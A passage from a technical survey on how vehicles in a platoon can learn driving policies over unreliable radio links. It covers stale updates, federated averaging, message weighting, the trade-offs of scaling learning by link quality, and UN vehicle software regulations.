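| 1 step in 99% of cases, 200 steps in 1% | 2.99 | 200 | 80 |
| Any number from 1 to 200, equally likely | 100.5 | 200 | 2,030 |

Skipping updates suits a link that usually works but occasionally fails for a long time. If delays are usually long, the adaptive rule's guarantee is much weaker.

The simulation by Adibi and colleagues used the second pattern. A critic with ten parameters evaluated a fixed policy in a random problem with 20 states, using a step size of 0.35 under each rule. The adaptive rule converged more slowly than the plain one but ended with a smaller error, as the theorems predict. Because the step size was the same, the test did not show the adaptive rule's main advantage, which is allowing a larger step when the longest delay is very long.

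### Which assumptions a platoon breaks

The theorems depend on four conditions that matter for a platoon:

- **One learner in a world that does not change.** This fails if the vehicle ahead also learns. It also fails if the follower changes its own policy, because it then collects different data. The staleness test misses the first problem, because a neighbour's policy can change while the follower's parameters stand still.
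- **Bounded delay.** A lost message never arrives, and a jammer can block messages for as long as it keeps transmitting. The bound on the adaptive rule's error doesn't contain the longest delay, but the theorem still assumes that one exists.
- **Honest data.** The model contains no attacker, so observations can be late but not false. A false message that arrives on time passes the staleness test.
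- **A strongly monotone problem.** From every θ, the average direction must pull towards a single solution θ*, and the pull must grow at least in proportion to the distance. This holds for critics that are linear in a fixed set of features, but not in general for neural networks. Adibi and colleagues leave neural networks, and methods that train a policy and a critic together, to future work.

A platoon of vehicles that all learn with neural networks breaks the first and last conditions even with a perfect radio link.

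The averaging in the proof also requires that the delay not depend on what the vehicle observes. In the jamming simulations described earlier, an attacker could block messages only while the leader was slowing down. A rule that skipped late updates would then mostly discard experiences of braking.

### Several learners and one server

Members of the same group have extended both rules to several learners that share a server. Dal Fabbro, Adibi and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Multi-Agent TD Learning*, average whatever directions the server has from N agents, each with its own delay:

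θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (α/N)·Σ g(θ(t−dᵢ), oᵢ(t−dᵢ))

With suitable step sizes, the part of the error due to noise falls in proportion to the number of agents, N, so ten agents can need about a tenth as many steps as one. The longest delay, d_max, still slows learning because the bound depends on t_mix + d_max.

*DASA* (Dal Fabbro, Adibi and colleagues, 2024) presents the adaptive version, which does not depend on the longest delay and needs no upper limit on it. The server ranks the agents by the distance between the current parameters and those each agent used. If the median distance is within a threshold, the server averages the updates from the closest half of the agents. Otherwise it makes no update. With six agents and a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0058. If the distances are 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.05, the server uses the first three agents.

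Both theorems assume that the server's messages reach the agents without delay. Like much federated reinforcement learning, they also assume that each agent works on its own independent copy of the same problem, which is not true of vehicles in one platoon. If the last vehicles always had the worst links, DASA might never use their data. A dishonest vehicle with a good link would almost always be in the closest half, so a server would also need a defence such as the trimming described earlier.

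Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, reduce communication by having a learner send nothing when it has little new to report. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied collisions in platoons of eight.) Their method, lazily aggregated policy gradient, has each learner compare its new gradient with the last one it sent. Learner m sends the difference δₘ only if

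‖δₘ‖² ≥ (1/(α²M²))·Σ ξⱼ·‖θ(k+1−j) − θ(k−j)‖² + 6σₘ²

where M is the number of learners, the weights ξⱼ say how much recent parameter changes count, and σₘ² is an estimate of the noise in the gradient. Small differences are not worth sending if the parameters are changing quickly or the gradient is noisy. If a learner sends nothing, the controller reuses its old gradient.

In simulations where agents moved to assigned landmarks, this method needed about as many rounds of learning as the ordinary one but fewer messages. It was not designed to handle lost messages. When a learner's message doesn't arrive, the controller can't tell whether the learner had nothing new to report or the message was lost.

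A single lost message can also cause a lasting error, because learners send only the changes in their gradients. Suppose a learner's gradient falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the message "−1.5" is lost. If the gradient then falls to 0.4, the learner sends "−0.1" and the controller calculates 1.9 instead of 0.4. A platoon would need confirmation that each message had arrived, or regular messages containing the full gradient.

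### A cap on policy change

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how much a policy can gain from one batch of data. It requires a policy that assigns a probability to each action. Let ρ be the probability of a recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

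Here A is an estimate of how much better the action was than the old policy's average, and ε is a chosen constant, often 0.2. The clip function replaces any value of ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range.

Suppose the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and the data suggest the action was good. With ε = 0.2, raising its probability above 12% brings no further gain, however large the reported reward was. If the data suggest the action was bad, lowering its probability below 8% brings no further gain. The limit is soft because other experiences in the batch can still push the probability past it.

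*Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints* (Xiong and Singh, 2026) describes clipping as a common way to reduce random variation when a learner reuses old data. Clipping caps how much each batch can change an action's probability. It needs no measure of link quality, so it also limits the immediate harm from undetected faults. But each batch starts from the policy that the last one produced, so the changes compound. If each batch can raise an action's probability by up to 20% of its current value, ten consecutive batches with the same false reward could raise it from 10% to 62%. The cap also slows the correction afterwards.

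Boin and colleagues' policy outputs a single command, so it has no action probabilities to compare. An engineer could instead limit how much each update changes the command in a fixed set of test situations, for instance to 0.1 m/s².

### Weighting messages by reliability

A vehicle may be able to tell which message is wrong. In *ADMAC*, the system that Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) present in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, an agent gives each message a weight between 0 and 1. It calculates its preference for each action as

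v = b(h) + Σ wⱼ·f(o, mⱼ)

where h is the agent's memory, o its own observation and mⱼ the message from agent j. The function b gives the preferences without messages, and f gives the change each message suggests. A second network estimates wⱼ from the agent's memory and observation and the message itself. The softmax function then turns the preferences into probabilities.

Suppose a follower's preference is 1 for holding its speed and 0 for braking, and a message adds 3 to the preference for braking. With a weight of 1 on that addition, the follower brakes with a probability of 88%. The probability falls to 40% with a weight of 0.2 and to 27% with a weight of 0.

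Yu and colleagues report that ADMAC was more robust than three alternatives under four kinds of attack in simulated search and collection tasks with five agents. But ADMAC's weights came into use only after the agents had finished training their policies, so they affected the agents' actions and not their learning. The same weights could plausibly scale policy updates too, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

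The weights would be difficult to train in a vehicle that is still learning. ADMAC labels a message reliable if it favours the action that the trained policy would most likely choose without interference, and a policy that is still changing provides no fixed standard for these labels.

In a platoon, a true warning could briefly look false if the message reports braking before the follower's radar can detect it. An estimator that relied too heavily on radar would give the least weight to the most valuable warnings. Before learning from the message, the follower could wait a second and then check it against its radar measurements.

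### Waiting for the missing data

As described earlier, a follower can wait for late messages before it calculates a reward, because learning is less urgent than driving. Once all the data for an earlier step k have arrived, the vehicle makes the update

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α·g(θ(t), o(k))

This combines an old observation with the current parameters. By the definition Adibi and colleagues use, its staleness is zero.

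To postpone an update, the vehicle must detect which messages are missing, for instance from sequence numbers or timestamps. It also needs a way to request them again and a time limit after which it stops waiting. If a reward depends on messages from four other vehicles and each arrives 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four arrive in only 66% of cases, so without retransmission the vehicle would have to discard about a third of its experience.

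*Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (Talli, Mason and colleagues, 2025) separates control from learning in a similar way, though not for vehicles. One device observes a system and sends short descriptions of its state over an unreliable link to another, which controls the system and receives the rewards. The devices exchange no gradients. At the end of each training round, the controller sends back its actions and rewards, which the observer uses to improve its descriptions. Talli and colleagues assume this return path is perfect because lost data can be sent again and a delay does not harm learning.

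In tests with delays taken from 5G recordings, the method lost a third as much reward as conventional methods. It is designed for one sender and one receiver, so it could represent a predecessor and its follower but not a whole platoon.

Waiting has a cost if the policy changes in the meantime, because the old data then show the results of actions that the vehicle might no longer choose. A common correction multiplies each experience by the action's probability now, divided by its probability then. If an action's probability has risen from 1% to 50%, the weight is 50, and a single experience can dominate a batch. (Boin and colleagues' critic doesn't need this correction, because it can learn from actions that an older policy chose.)

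Xiong and Singh study agents that learn their rewards only in occasional communication rounds. Their method keeps these weights small by predicting how the policies will change before the next round. The agents try out the predicted policies in advance and share the results in a single round. For a simple class of cooperative games, the number of rounds grows with ε^(−3/4), where ε is now the permitted distance from a stable solution. Making ε ten times smaller takes about 5.6 times as many rounds, but about 560 times as many samples. They also report good results with few rounds in more complex simulations.

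To collect these samples, a platoon would have to drive with policies that its vehicles had only predicted. This is acceptable in a simulator, but on the road it would mean fewer radio messages but more untested driving.

### Learning less from bad outcomes

Hysteretic and lenient learning scale each update according to whether the outcome was good or bad. Both address the credit assignment problem in teams whose members learn at the same time. If an agent learns fully from every poor reward a teammate caused, it may abandon an action that would work well once its teammates improve.

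Let δ be the difference between the outcome and the critic's estimate:

δ = reward + γ·Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u)

A hysteretic learner uses two step sizes:

Q ← Q + α·δ if δ ≥ 0

Q ← Q + β·δ if δ < 0, with β smaller than α

A lenient learner ignores some bad outcomes. When δ is negative, it applies the update with a probability that starts low and rises each time it tries the same action in the same situation. By the time it applies most of these updates, its teammates should have learned to behave more predictably. Neither method measures link quality or checks who caused the bad outcome.

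This optimism is dangerous when the bad outcome is a near collision. Suppose a short gap costs nothing 95% of the time but leads to a near collision with a reward of −10 in the other 5%, while a longer gap always has a reward of −0.1. Ignoring later rewards, an ordinary learner values the short gap at −0.5 on average and chooses the longer one. For a hysteretic learner, the value of the short gap settles where the upward and downward changes balance:

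Q = −10·0.05·β/(0.95·α + 0.05·β)

If β is a tenth of α, this is −0.052, so the hysteretic learner ranks the short gap higher even though the danger is unchanged.

Lenient learning also handles rare events poorly. It ignores bad outcomes most often in situations it has seldom experienced, and dangerous situations are usually rare. A follower might dismiss its first few near collisions as a teammate's mistakes and then collide.

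The follower needs to learn from the near collision even if the vehicle ahead caused it, because a predecessor that sometimes brakes hard without warning is a good reason to keep a longer gap. Engineers who used either method in a platoon could apply it only to comfort and efficiency, and let the follower learn at full strength from any dangerously short gap that its own radar measured.

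## Should a vehicle learn less when the link is poor?

The case for scaling back rests on four claims:

- A poor radio link makes policy updates less reliable.
- Unreliable updates can harm the platoon.
- The vehicle can measure how good its link is.
- Learning less at those times prevents more harm than it causes.

No published study appears to have tested the rule directly by scaling updates to a platoon's driving policy according to measured link quality. The closest work is a scheme by Wu and colleagues for choosing whose update a platoon leader collects, based partly on link strength, but its shared model classifies images of terrain. The leader's learner also loses more reward the longer a follower goes without contributing, so a weak link becomes less of a reason to leave a follower out as time passes.

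### Which updates a poor link spoils

A radio link can affect an update only through the data sent over it. If a follower calculates its reward from radar, the reward is correct no matter how many messages are lost. If it uses an old position, the error can be large, but a timestamp removes most of it and waiting for the late message can remove the rest. So the same poor link can produce an update that is badly wrong, slightly wrong or correct.

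The theorem by Adibi and colleagues suggests that ordinary radio delays alone should do little damage when the data are correct. The state of the link is a poorer guide to how much a vehicle should learn from an experience than a record, kept with that experience, of which parts of the reward came from messages and how old those messages were.

The evidence that bad updates harm a platoon is indirect. Vehicles with badly learned policies collided in simulation, and a theorem shows that one agent can control what a whole network learns. But none of these studies measured how the vehicles behind are affected when a poor link causes a few wrong updates to one vehicle in a platoon that already drove well. Harm is plausible, but its size is unknown, so nobody can say yet whether it outweighs the downside of learning less.

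### Measuring the link

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2026), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links*, study devices that share learned models directly with their neighbours. Each receiver keeps a running estimate q of the share of a neighbour's data that gets through:

q ← 0.95·q + 0.05·c

where c is the share of the latest transmission that arrived. Suppose a follower applied this to ordinary platoon messages, ten per second, with c equal to 1 for a message that arrives and 0 for one that doesn't. If the link suddenly dropped from delivering every message to delivering half, the estimate would on average still be 80% after one second, and would take about four and a half seconds to fall to 55%. That is too slow for a decision about braking. It is fast enough for learning, because the vehicle can store an experience and assign its weight later.

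A more serious problem is that the estimate changes only when something arrives. The procedure by Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya leaves q unchanged when less than a tenth of a transmission gets through, so a link that failed completely would keep its last good score. A platoon can avoid this fairly easily, because its messages are due at regular times and a follower can count each missing one as a zero.

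*QoS-Aware Federated Learning for Multimodal In-Cabin Interaction in Smart Vehicles* (Gül, Nakıp and colleagues, 2026) fills the same gap differently. Each vehicle estimates its data rate from recent successful transmissions. If it has sent nothing for too long, it measures how clearly it receives the pilot signals in regular safety messages. This would detect a weak signal, but not a sender that holds its messages back because of congestion.

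Xu and colleagues, who developed DCT-MARL, object to controllers that weight messages by link quality alone, because even a perfect measurement of link quality doesn't tell the vehicle how much a message matters. They argue that the vehicle ahead matters most when a driver accelerates, because it determines whether there is room to speed up, and that the vehicle behind becomes more important when the driver brakes.

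### When the same weight helps and when it harms

A model with one learned number shows what down-weighting does. Let the number be the extra time gap, in seconds, that a follower adds to its normal one, and suppose that zero is right when the link is good. A fraction p of the updates comes from periods with a poor link. These point to a different target, b, and get the weight w. The learned value θ settles where the two pulls balance:

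(1 − p)·(0 − θ) + p·w·(b − θ) = 0

which gives

θ = p·w·b/(1 − p + p·w).

If the shift is false because old messages have corrupted the reward, the correct θ is zero. With p = 0.3 and b = 1, the error in θ is then 0.30 at full weight, 0.08 at w = 0.2 and 0 at w = 0. The error falls only because the vehicle weights its updates differently in the two kinds of period. If it shrinks all its updates equally, w multiplies both pulls and cancels, so the error is still 0.30 but the vehicle takes longer to reach it.

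Now suppose the shift is real. In an earlier example, a follower needed a time gap of 0.37 s with messages and 1.46 s without them, so an extra second is about what a lost link requires. The learned values are the same as before, but they now have to serve two different situations:

| Weight w | Learned value | Error if the shift is false | Error on a good link if the shift is real | Error on a poor link if the shift is real |
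|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

At w = 0, the follower keeps a gap that is one second too short whenever its link is poor. Its average squared error over the whole journey is 0.30, compared with 0.21 at full weight.

Reality may lie between these cases. If the data point to b but the correct target on a poor link is r, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

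w = r·(1 − p)/(b − p·r).

The right weight is 0 when none of the shift is real, 0.41 when half of it is, and 1 when all of it is. The weight therefore depends on r, and measurements of the radio link cannot determine r.

The compromise is unnecessary if the follower's state includes link quality, because the follower can then learn separate values for good and poor links. The value for good links is zero at any weight. The value for poor links moves to b at any weight above zero, but more slowly when the weight is small. With a step size of 0.01, 100 updates move it 63% of the way to b at full weight and 18% at w = 0.2. If b is correct, scaling only delays useful learning. If b is false, the follower still learns the wrong gap for poor links, but the mistake no longer affects its driving on good ones.

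Real policies won't separate the two situations this neatly, because a neural network uses many of the same parameters for both. Still, including link quality in the state achieves much of what scaling was meant to achieve, without leaving the vehicle untrained. The platoon controllers that include message delay in the state already partly do this.

### An argument for learning more from poor links

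When vehicles share parameters, packet loss already reduces the influence of a vehicle with a poor link. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya consider devices that send their models in packets of 1,400 bytes and never resend a lost one. The receiver fills any gaps with its own parameters. If θⱼ is the sender's value of a parameter, θᵢ the receiver's, and q the share of packets that arrives, what the receiver averages in is, on average,

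q·θⱼ + (1 − q)·θᵢ.

Suppose the sender's value is 1, the receiver's is 0 and half the packets arrive. The sender then contributes 0.5 instead of 1. If the platoon also multiplied the contribution by a link-quality weight of 0.5, it would count the packet loss twice and reduce the contribution to 0.25.

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya instead give more weight to neighbours with poor links, by dividing each neighbour's weight by the estimated q. They reduce the weight only for the age of the model. In simulations with 20 devices and half of all packets lost, their method classified 73.2% of handwritten characters correctly, against 67.3% for the next-best method. On small photographs it reached 49.4%. They report 37.2% for the runner-up, but another method in their results scored 39.5%. With a different arrangement of links and 10% loss, their method scored 68.2% on handwritten characters, against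 68.6% for a simpler method.

They also tested plain averaging that discards every incomplete model. It scored 29.7% on the characters at every loss rate, because no complete model ever arrived and each device learned alone. A platoon would face the same difficulty. Boin and colleagues' policy and critic have about 75,000 parameters, which fill roughly 215 such packets. If packets are lost independently, all 215 arrive only 12% of the time at a 1% loss rate, and almost never at 10%.

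This argument applies to parameters that are correct but incomplete. If a poor link has corrupted the reward from which a vehicle learned, dividing by q spreads the mistake further. An insider can also exploit the division. If it sends only a tenth of its packets, always the same ones, the receiver's estimate of q falls to 0.1 and the insider's weight rises to 10. For a receiver with three honest neighbours on perfect links, the insider's values then make up 71% of the average for the parameters in those packets, compared with 20% under equal averaging.

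Learning should therefore get more weight when the poor link has lost information and less when it has delivered false information. The same loss rate can occur in either case, so the loss rate alone can't determine which correction to make.

### A tunnel, a jammer, a liar and a bad driver

If a truck loses its messages in a one-minute tunnel twice a day and makes ten decisions per second, it collects 1,200 experiences of driving without messages every day. With a weight of zero, it learns nothing from them and is no better prepared for the tunnel after a year than on the first day. This matters less if conventional ACC takes over in the tunnel and lengthens the gap, but the learned policy still has to handle the approach, when messages are beginning to fail and ACC has not yet taken over.

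Tunnels also cut off satellite positioning. If the radio link between neighbouring trucks survives, their messages may arrive on time but report less accurate positions. A vehicle that adjusts its learning only for link quality would then give full weight to the least accurate positions.

The rule lets anyone with a transmitter stop the vehicle from learning by jamming the link. That would help an attacker who controls the vehicle ahead, because Xu and colleagues' defence against insider attacks depends on regular relearning.

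The jammer can distort the training data even if the link is good on average. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes during 5% of the journey and the jammer blocks all messages at exactly those times. Then 95% of messages arrive, but giving zero weight to experiences with blocked messages removes every experience of braking from the training data. The follower learns from the rest that short gaps carry no penalty. The designer can prevent this by keeping the full weight of any experience whose state and reward came from the follower's own sensors.

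Scaling the weight of data by link quality leaves false messages sent over a perfect link at full weight, and can increase their influence. If an attacker supplies a fifth of the data over a perfect link, and poor links halve the weight of the honest vehicles' data, the attacker's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 33%.

A follower most needs to learn when the vehicle ahead is faulty. If that vehicle has begun to brake late and hard, the follower's low rewards correctly reflect the danger, and it is right to learn to keep a longer gap. A rule that reduces learning when the link is poor does not interfere while the link is good. But one electrical fault could weaken both the brakes and the transmitter, and the rule would then suppress learning just when the danger appeared.

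A technique from the insider study may help here. The defender learns from how much each measurement changes over a fixed interval, rather than from the measurement itself. A constant, unknown push from the other vehicle is present at both ends of the interval, so it cancels. The controller also accumulates the remaining gap error over time and corrects for it, which removes lasting offsets. Both steps deal with a steady fault without the defender needing to know its cause. Collecting data still takes seconds, so the gap and the brakes have to provide the immediate protection.

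### Vehicles that learn at different speeds

Link quality varies along a platoon, so a rule that ties learning to link quality makes some vehicles learn faster than others. Suppose two followers start with identical policies and both need to move a parameter from 0 to 1, with ten updates per second and a step size of 0.01. After 30 seconds, the follower whose updates have full weight has reached 0.95, while the one whose updates have a weight of 0.2 has reached 0.45, so the two now drive differently. The gap eventually closes if the target stays fixed, but not if it keeps moving.

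Jiang and colleagues consider it important that all vehicles have the same or similar policies, because a design can then work for platoons of different lengths. An engineer who tests one policy in every position also learns less if the policies of the vehicles on the road have become different.

A follower learns more easily behind a vehicle whose policy isn't changing, so a platoon might benefit from having its vehicles learn in turn, from front to back. Tying learning to link quality doesn't produce that order. A truck may block the signal to the second vehicle while the fifth has a perfect link, and the fifth then adapts quickly to vehicles whose policies are still changing.

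If the vehicles also share a model, the fast learners dominate it. Suppose four followers each send ten updates while a fifth, on a poor link, sends two. The fifth vehicle supplies 4.8% of the updates instead of 20%, even though it may be in the position most exposed to growing disturbances. *FedStaleWeight* (2024) reports this bias towards fast contributors in experiments where participants held different kinds of data. It gives slower participants more weight, identifying them by how stale their updates are.

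Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya use age in the opposite way, as do Gül and colleagues. They hold that an old update should count for less because it is out of date. Both positions are reasonable, since a slow vehicle's update can be out of date and also contain the only experience of driving in the last position. In a platoon, how much an old update should count probably depends on how fast the other vehicles' policies are changing. If those policies have nearly settled, an old update is still valid and there is little reason to discount it.

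### Three alternatives

Instead of scaling updates by link quality, a platoon can keep learning but suspend sharing, store its data until late messages arrive, or freeze its policies on the road. They respond differently to the same four cases:

| Approach | Tunnel | Jammer | False messages, perfect link | Faulty predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale updates by link quality | Learns little about driving there | Can stop learning | No protection | Learns, unless the link is poor too |
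| Learn locally, suspend sharing | Learns from its own sensors | Can stop sharing | No protection, and errors can spread | Learns |
| Store data, recompute rewards | Learns afterwards | Can postpone learning | No protection without a separate check | Learns slightly later |
| Freeze, retrain centrally | A later version can learn | Cannot change the policy on the road | The company can compare logs first | Policy doesn't change during the trip |

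### Learning alone until the link recovers

Gül and colleagues separate the decision to learn from the decision to share. A vehicle trains whenever it has enough new data and enough battery, whatever the state of its link. It then calculates a score for sending the result:

score = (novelty) − (transmission time) − (energy cost)

with a chosen weight on each term. Novelty is the squared distance between the vehicle's model and the last shared one it received. If the score is too low, the vehicle keeps the update and tries again later, and it may train further in the meantime.

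While a vehicle trains, a penalty keeps its model close to the shared one. The penalty decays exponentially with the age of the shared model, so the longer a vehicle is cut off, the more it learns from its own data. The server then gives the vehicle's update less weight if training started from an old model or the update came over an unreliable link.

The tests simulated ten vehicles for 300 seconds. Their shared model recognised driver states such as drowsiness, stress and distraction from video, body sensors and vehicle data. Compared with ordinary averaging, the method cut the data sent from 2,013 to 470 MB and the average latency from 1.60 to 1.18 s, with a loss of accuracy that Gül and colleagues call marginal. This supports separating the two decisions, but a wrong guess about drowsiness, unlike a wrong braking policy, doesn't change the data that other vehicles learn from.

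The novelty term could favor harmful updates in a platoon. A follower that has learned from a false reward while disconnected ends up far from the shared model, so the formula gives its update a high priority once the link recovers. Neither this term nor the drift threshold of Wu and colleagues, which uses the same kind of distance to exclude updates, can separate useful updates from mistaken ones. Before accepting such an update, the platoon could test the new policy on recorded traffic, including hard braking, and compare it with the old one.

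Suspending sharing also removes any protection it gives against failed training runs like the one in the simulations by Boin and colleagues. It would therefore be sensible for a follower learning alone to keep a copy of the last shared policy to return to if its own training fails.

### Sending the missing data later

If data collected over a poor link are bad because something is missing, the vehicle can try to obtain the missing data. Suppose a follower loses contact for one minute, and its predecessor has recorded a time, position, speed and acceleration ten times a second. At four bytes per number, that comes to 9.6 kB, or seven packets of 1,400 bytes. A single copy of the policy and critic takes about 300 kB, so sending the missing data needs far less radio capacity than sharing the policy and critic trained on them.

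The follower should correct the reward using the true positions and speeds from the log, but leave the state as what it knew when it acted, including the age of its last message. If it replaced that state with the true one, it would train its policy to rely on information it won't have the next time the link fails. With the original state and the corrected reward, it learns how to drive well on a poor link, which down-weighting would prevent it from learning.

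This works well for the tunnel and removes most of the reason for scaling, since the updates are reliable once the data are complete. It does not solve the problem when no vehicle can supply the missing messages later, for example because the predecessor has left the platoon, or when an insider has falsified the logs. The follower can check the log of the vehicle directly ahead against its own radar, but it needs independent reports to check the logs of other vehicles. Without them, it can skip the doubtful part of the reward and still learn from the gap it measured itself.

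### Training with bad links before deployment

A frozen policy avoids wrong updates on the road, but it must be trained beforehand to handle missing messages. Cai and Bouroche (2024), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control of CAVs*, do this by simulating different levels of packet loss in a line of automated and human-driven vehicles. As in DCT-MARL, a central critic is used only during training, and each vehicle then drives with a frozen policy.

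When a message goes missing, the vehicle uses the last values it received. Cai and Bouroche give the example of a vehicle last heard from at 100 m and 30 m/s. One second later it will be near 130 m, but the stored position is still 100 m. The state includes positions and speeds but not their age, so the policy can't distinguish fresh values from old ones. They also assume that messages arrive without delay. As printed, their reward function rewards deviation from the desired distance unless the weight is negative, presumably because of a sign error.

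A policy with frozen parameters can still adapt its actions to the link. If its state includes message age and recent braking by the vehicle ahead, it can keep a longer gap when messages stop or when that vehicle brakes erratically. This works only in situations resembling those in training, so the vehicle can't adapt to a truly new fault until the policy's next version.

### What the rules require when software changes

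UN Regulation No. 156 has governed software updates to vehicles since 2021. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates. It must assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved and, if so, go back to the approval authority. Under the regulation, an update is a package that brings the software to a new version, including changes to its parameters.

Central retraining fits this procedure because it produces a version that engineers can number, test and withdraw. A vehicle that changes its policy ten times a second produces no package and leaves no point at which anyone could assess the change. In a fleet of 200 such trucks, each would soon be running a different policy.

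The newer rules concern the automated driving system itself. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185, covering passenger and goods vehicles among others, so it could apply to a truck that follows with nobody in the cab. The Chinese and American platoons described earlier operate outside the agreement under which UN Regulations apply, though GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal for a parallel global regulation with similar content.

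According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system and must keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road. They must also show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. In March, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs). ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules emphasise software updates.

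For a vehicle that learns while driving, this approach is more open than a fixed test but also more demanding. The manufacturer would have to argue that every policy the vehicle might learn is safe, not just the one it left the factory with. Making smaller updates when the link is poor would do little to support that argument, because small updates can still add up to a large change.

A limit on the total distance from the approved policy would contribute more to safety. Suppose the learned command may never differ from the approved one by more than 0.1 m/s². The limit holds after any number of updates, and engineers could test the platoon with commands at both ends of the range. However, the vehicle could then learn little. The hand-designed controller from the first example adds 0.25 m/s² of acceleration for each metre of gap error. If that were the approved policy, a constant difference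 of 0.1 m/s² would shift the steady gap by only 0.4 m. A lost link requires an extra second of time gap, which is 25 m at motorway speed, so the approved policy would have to include it from the start.
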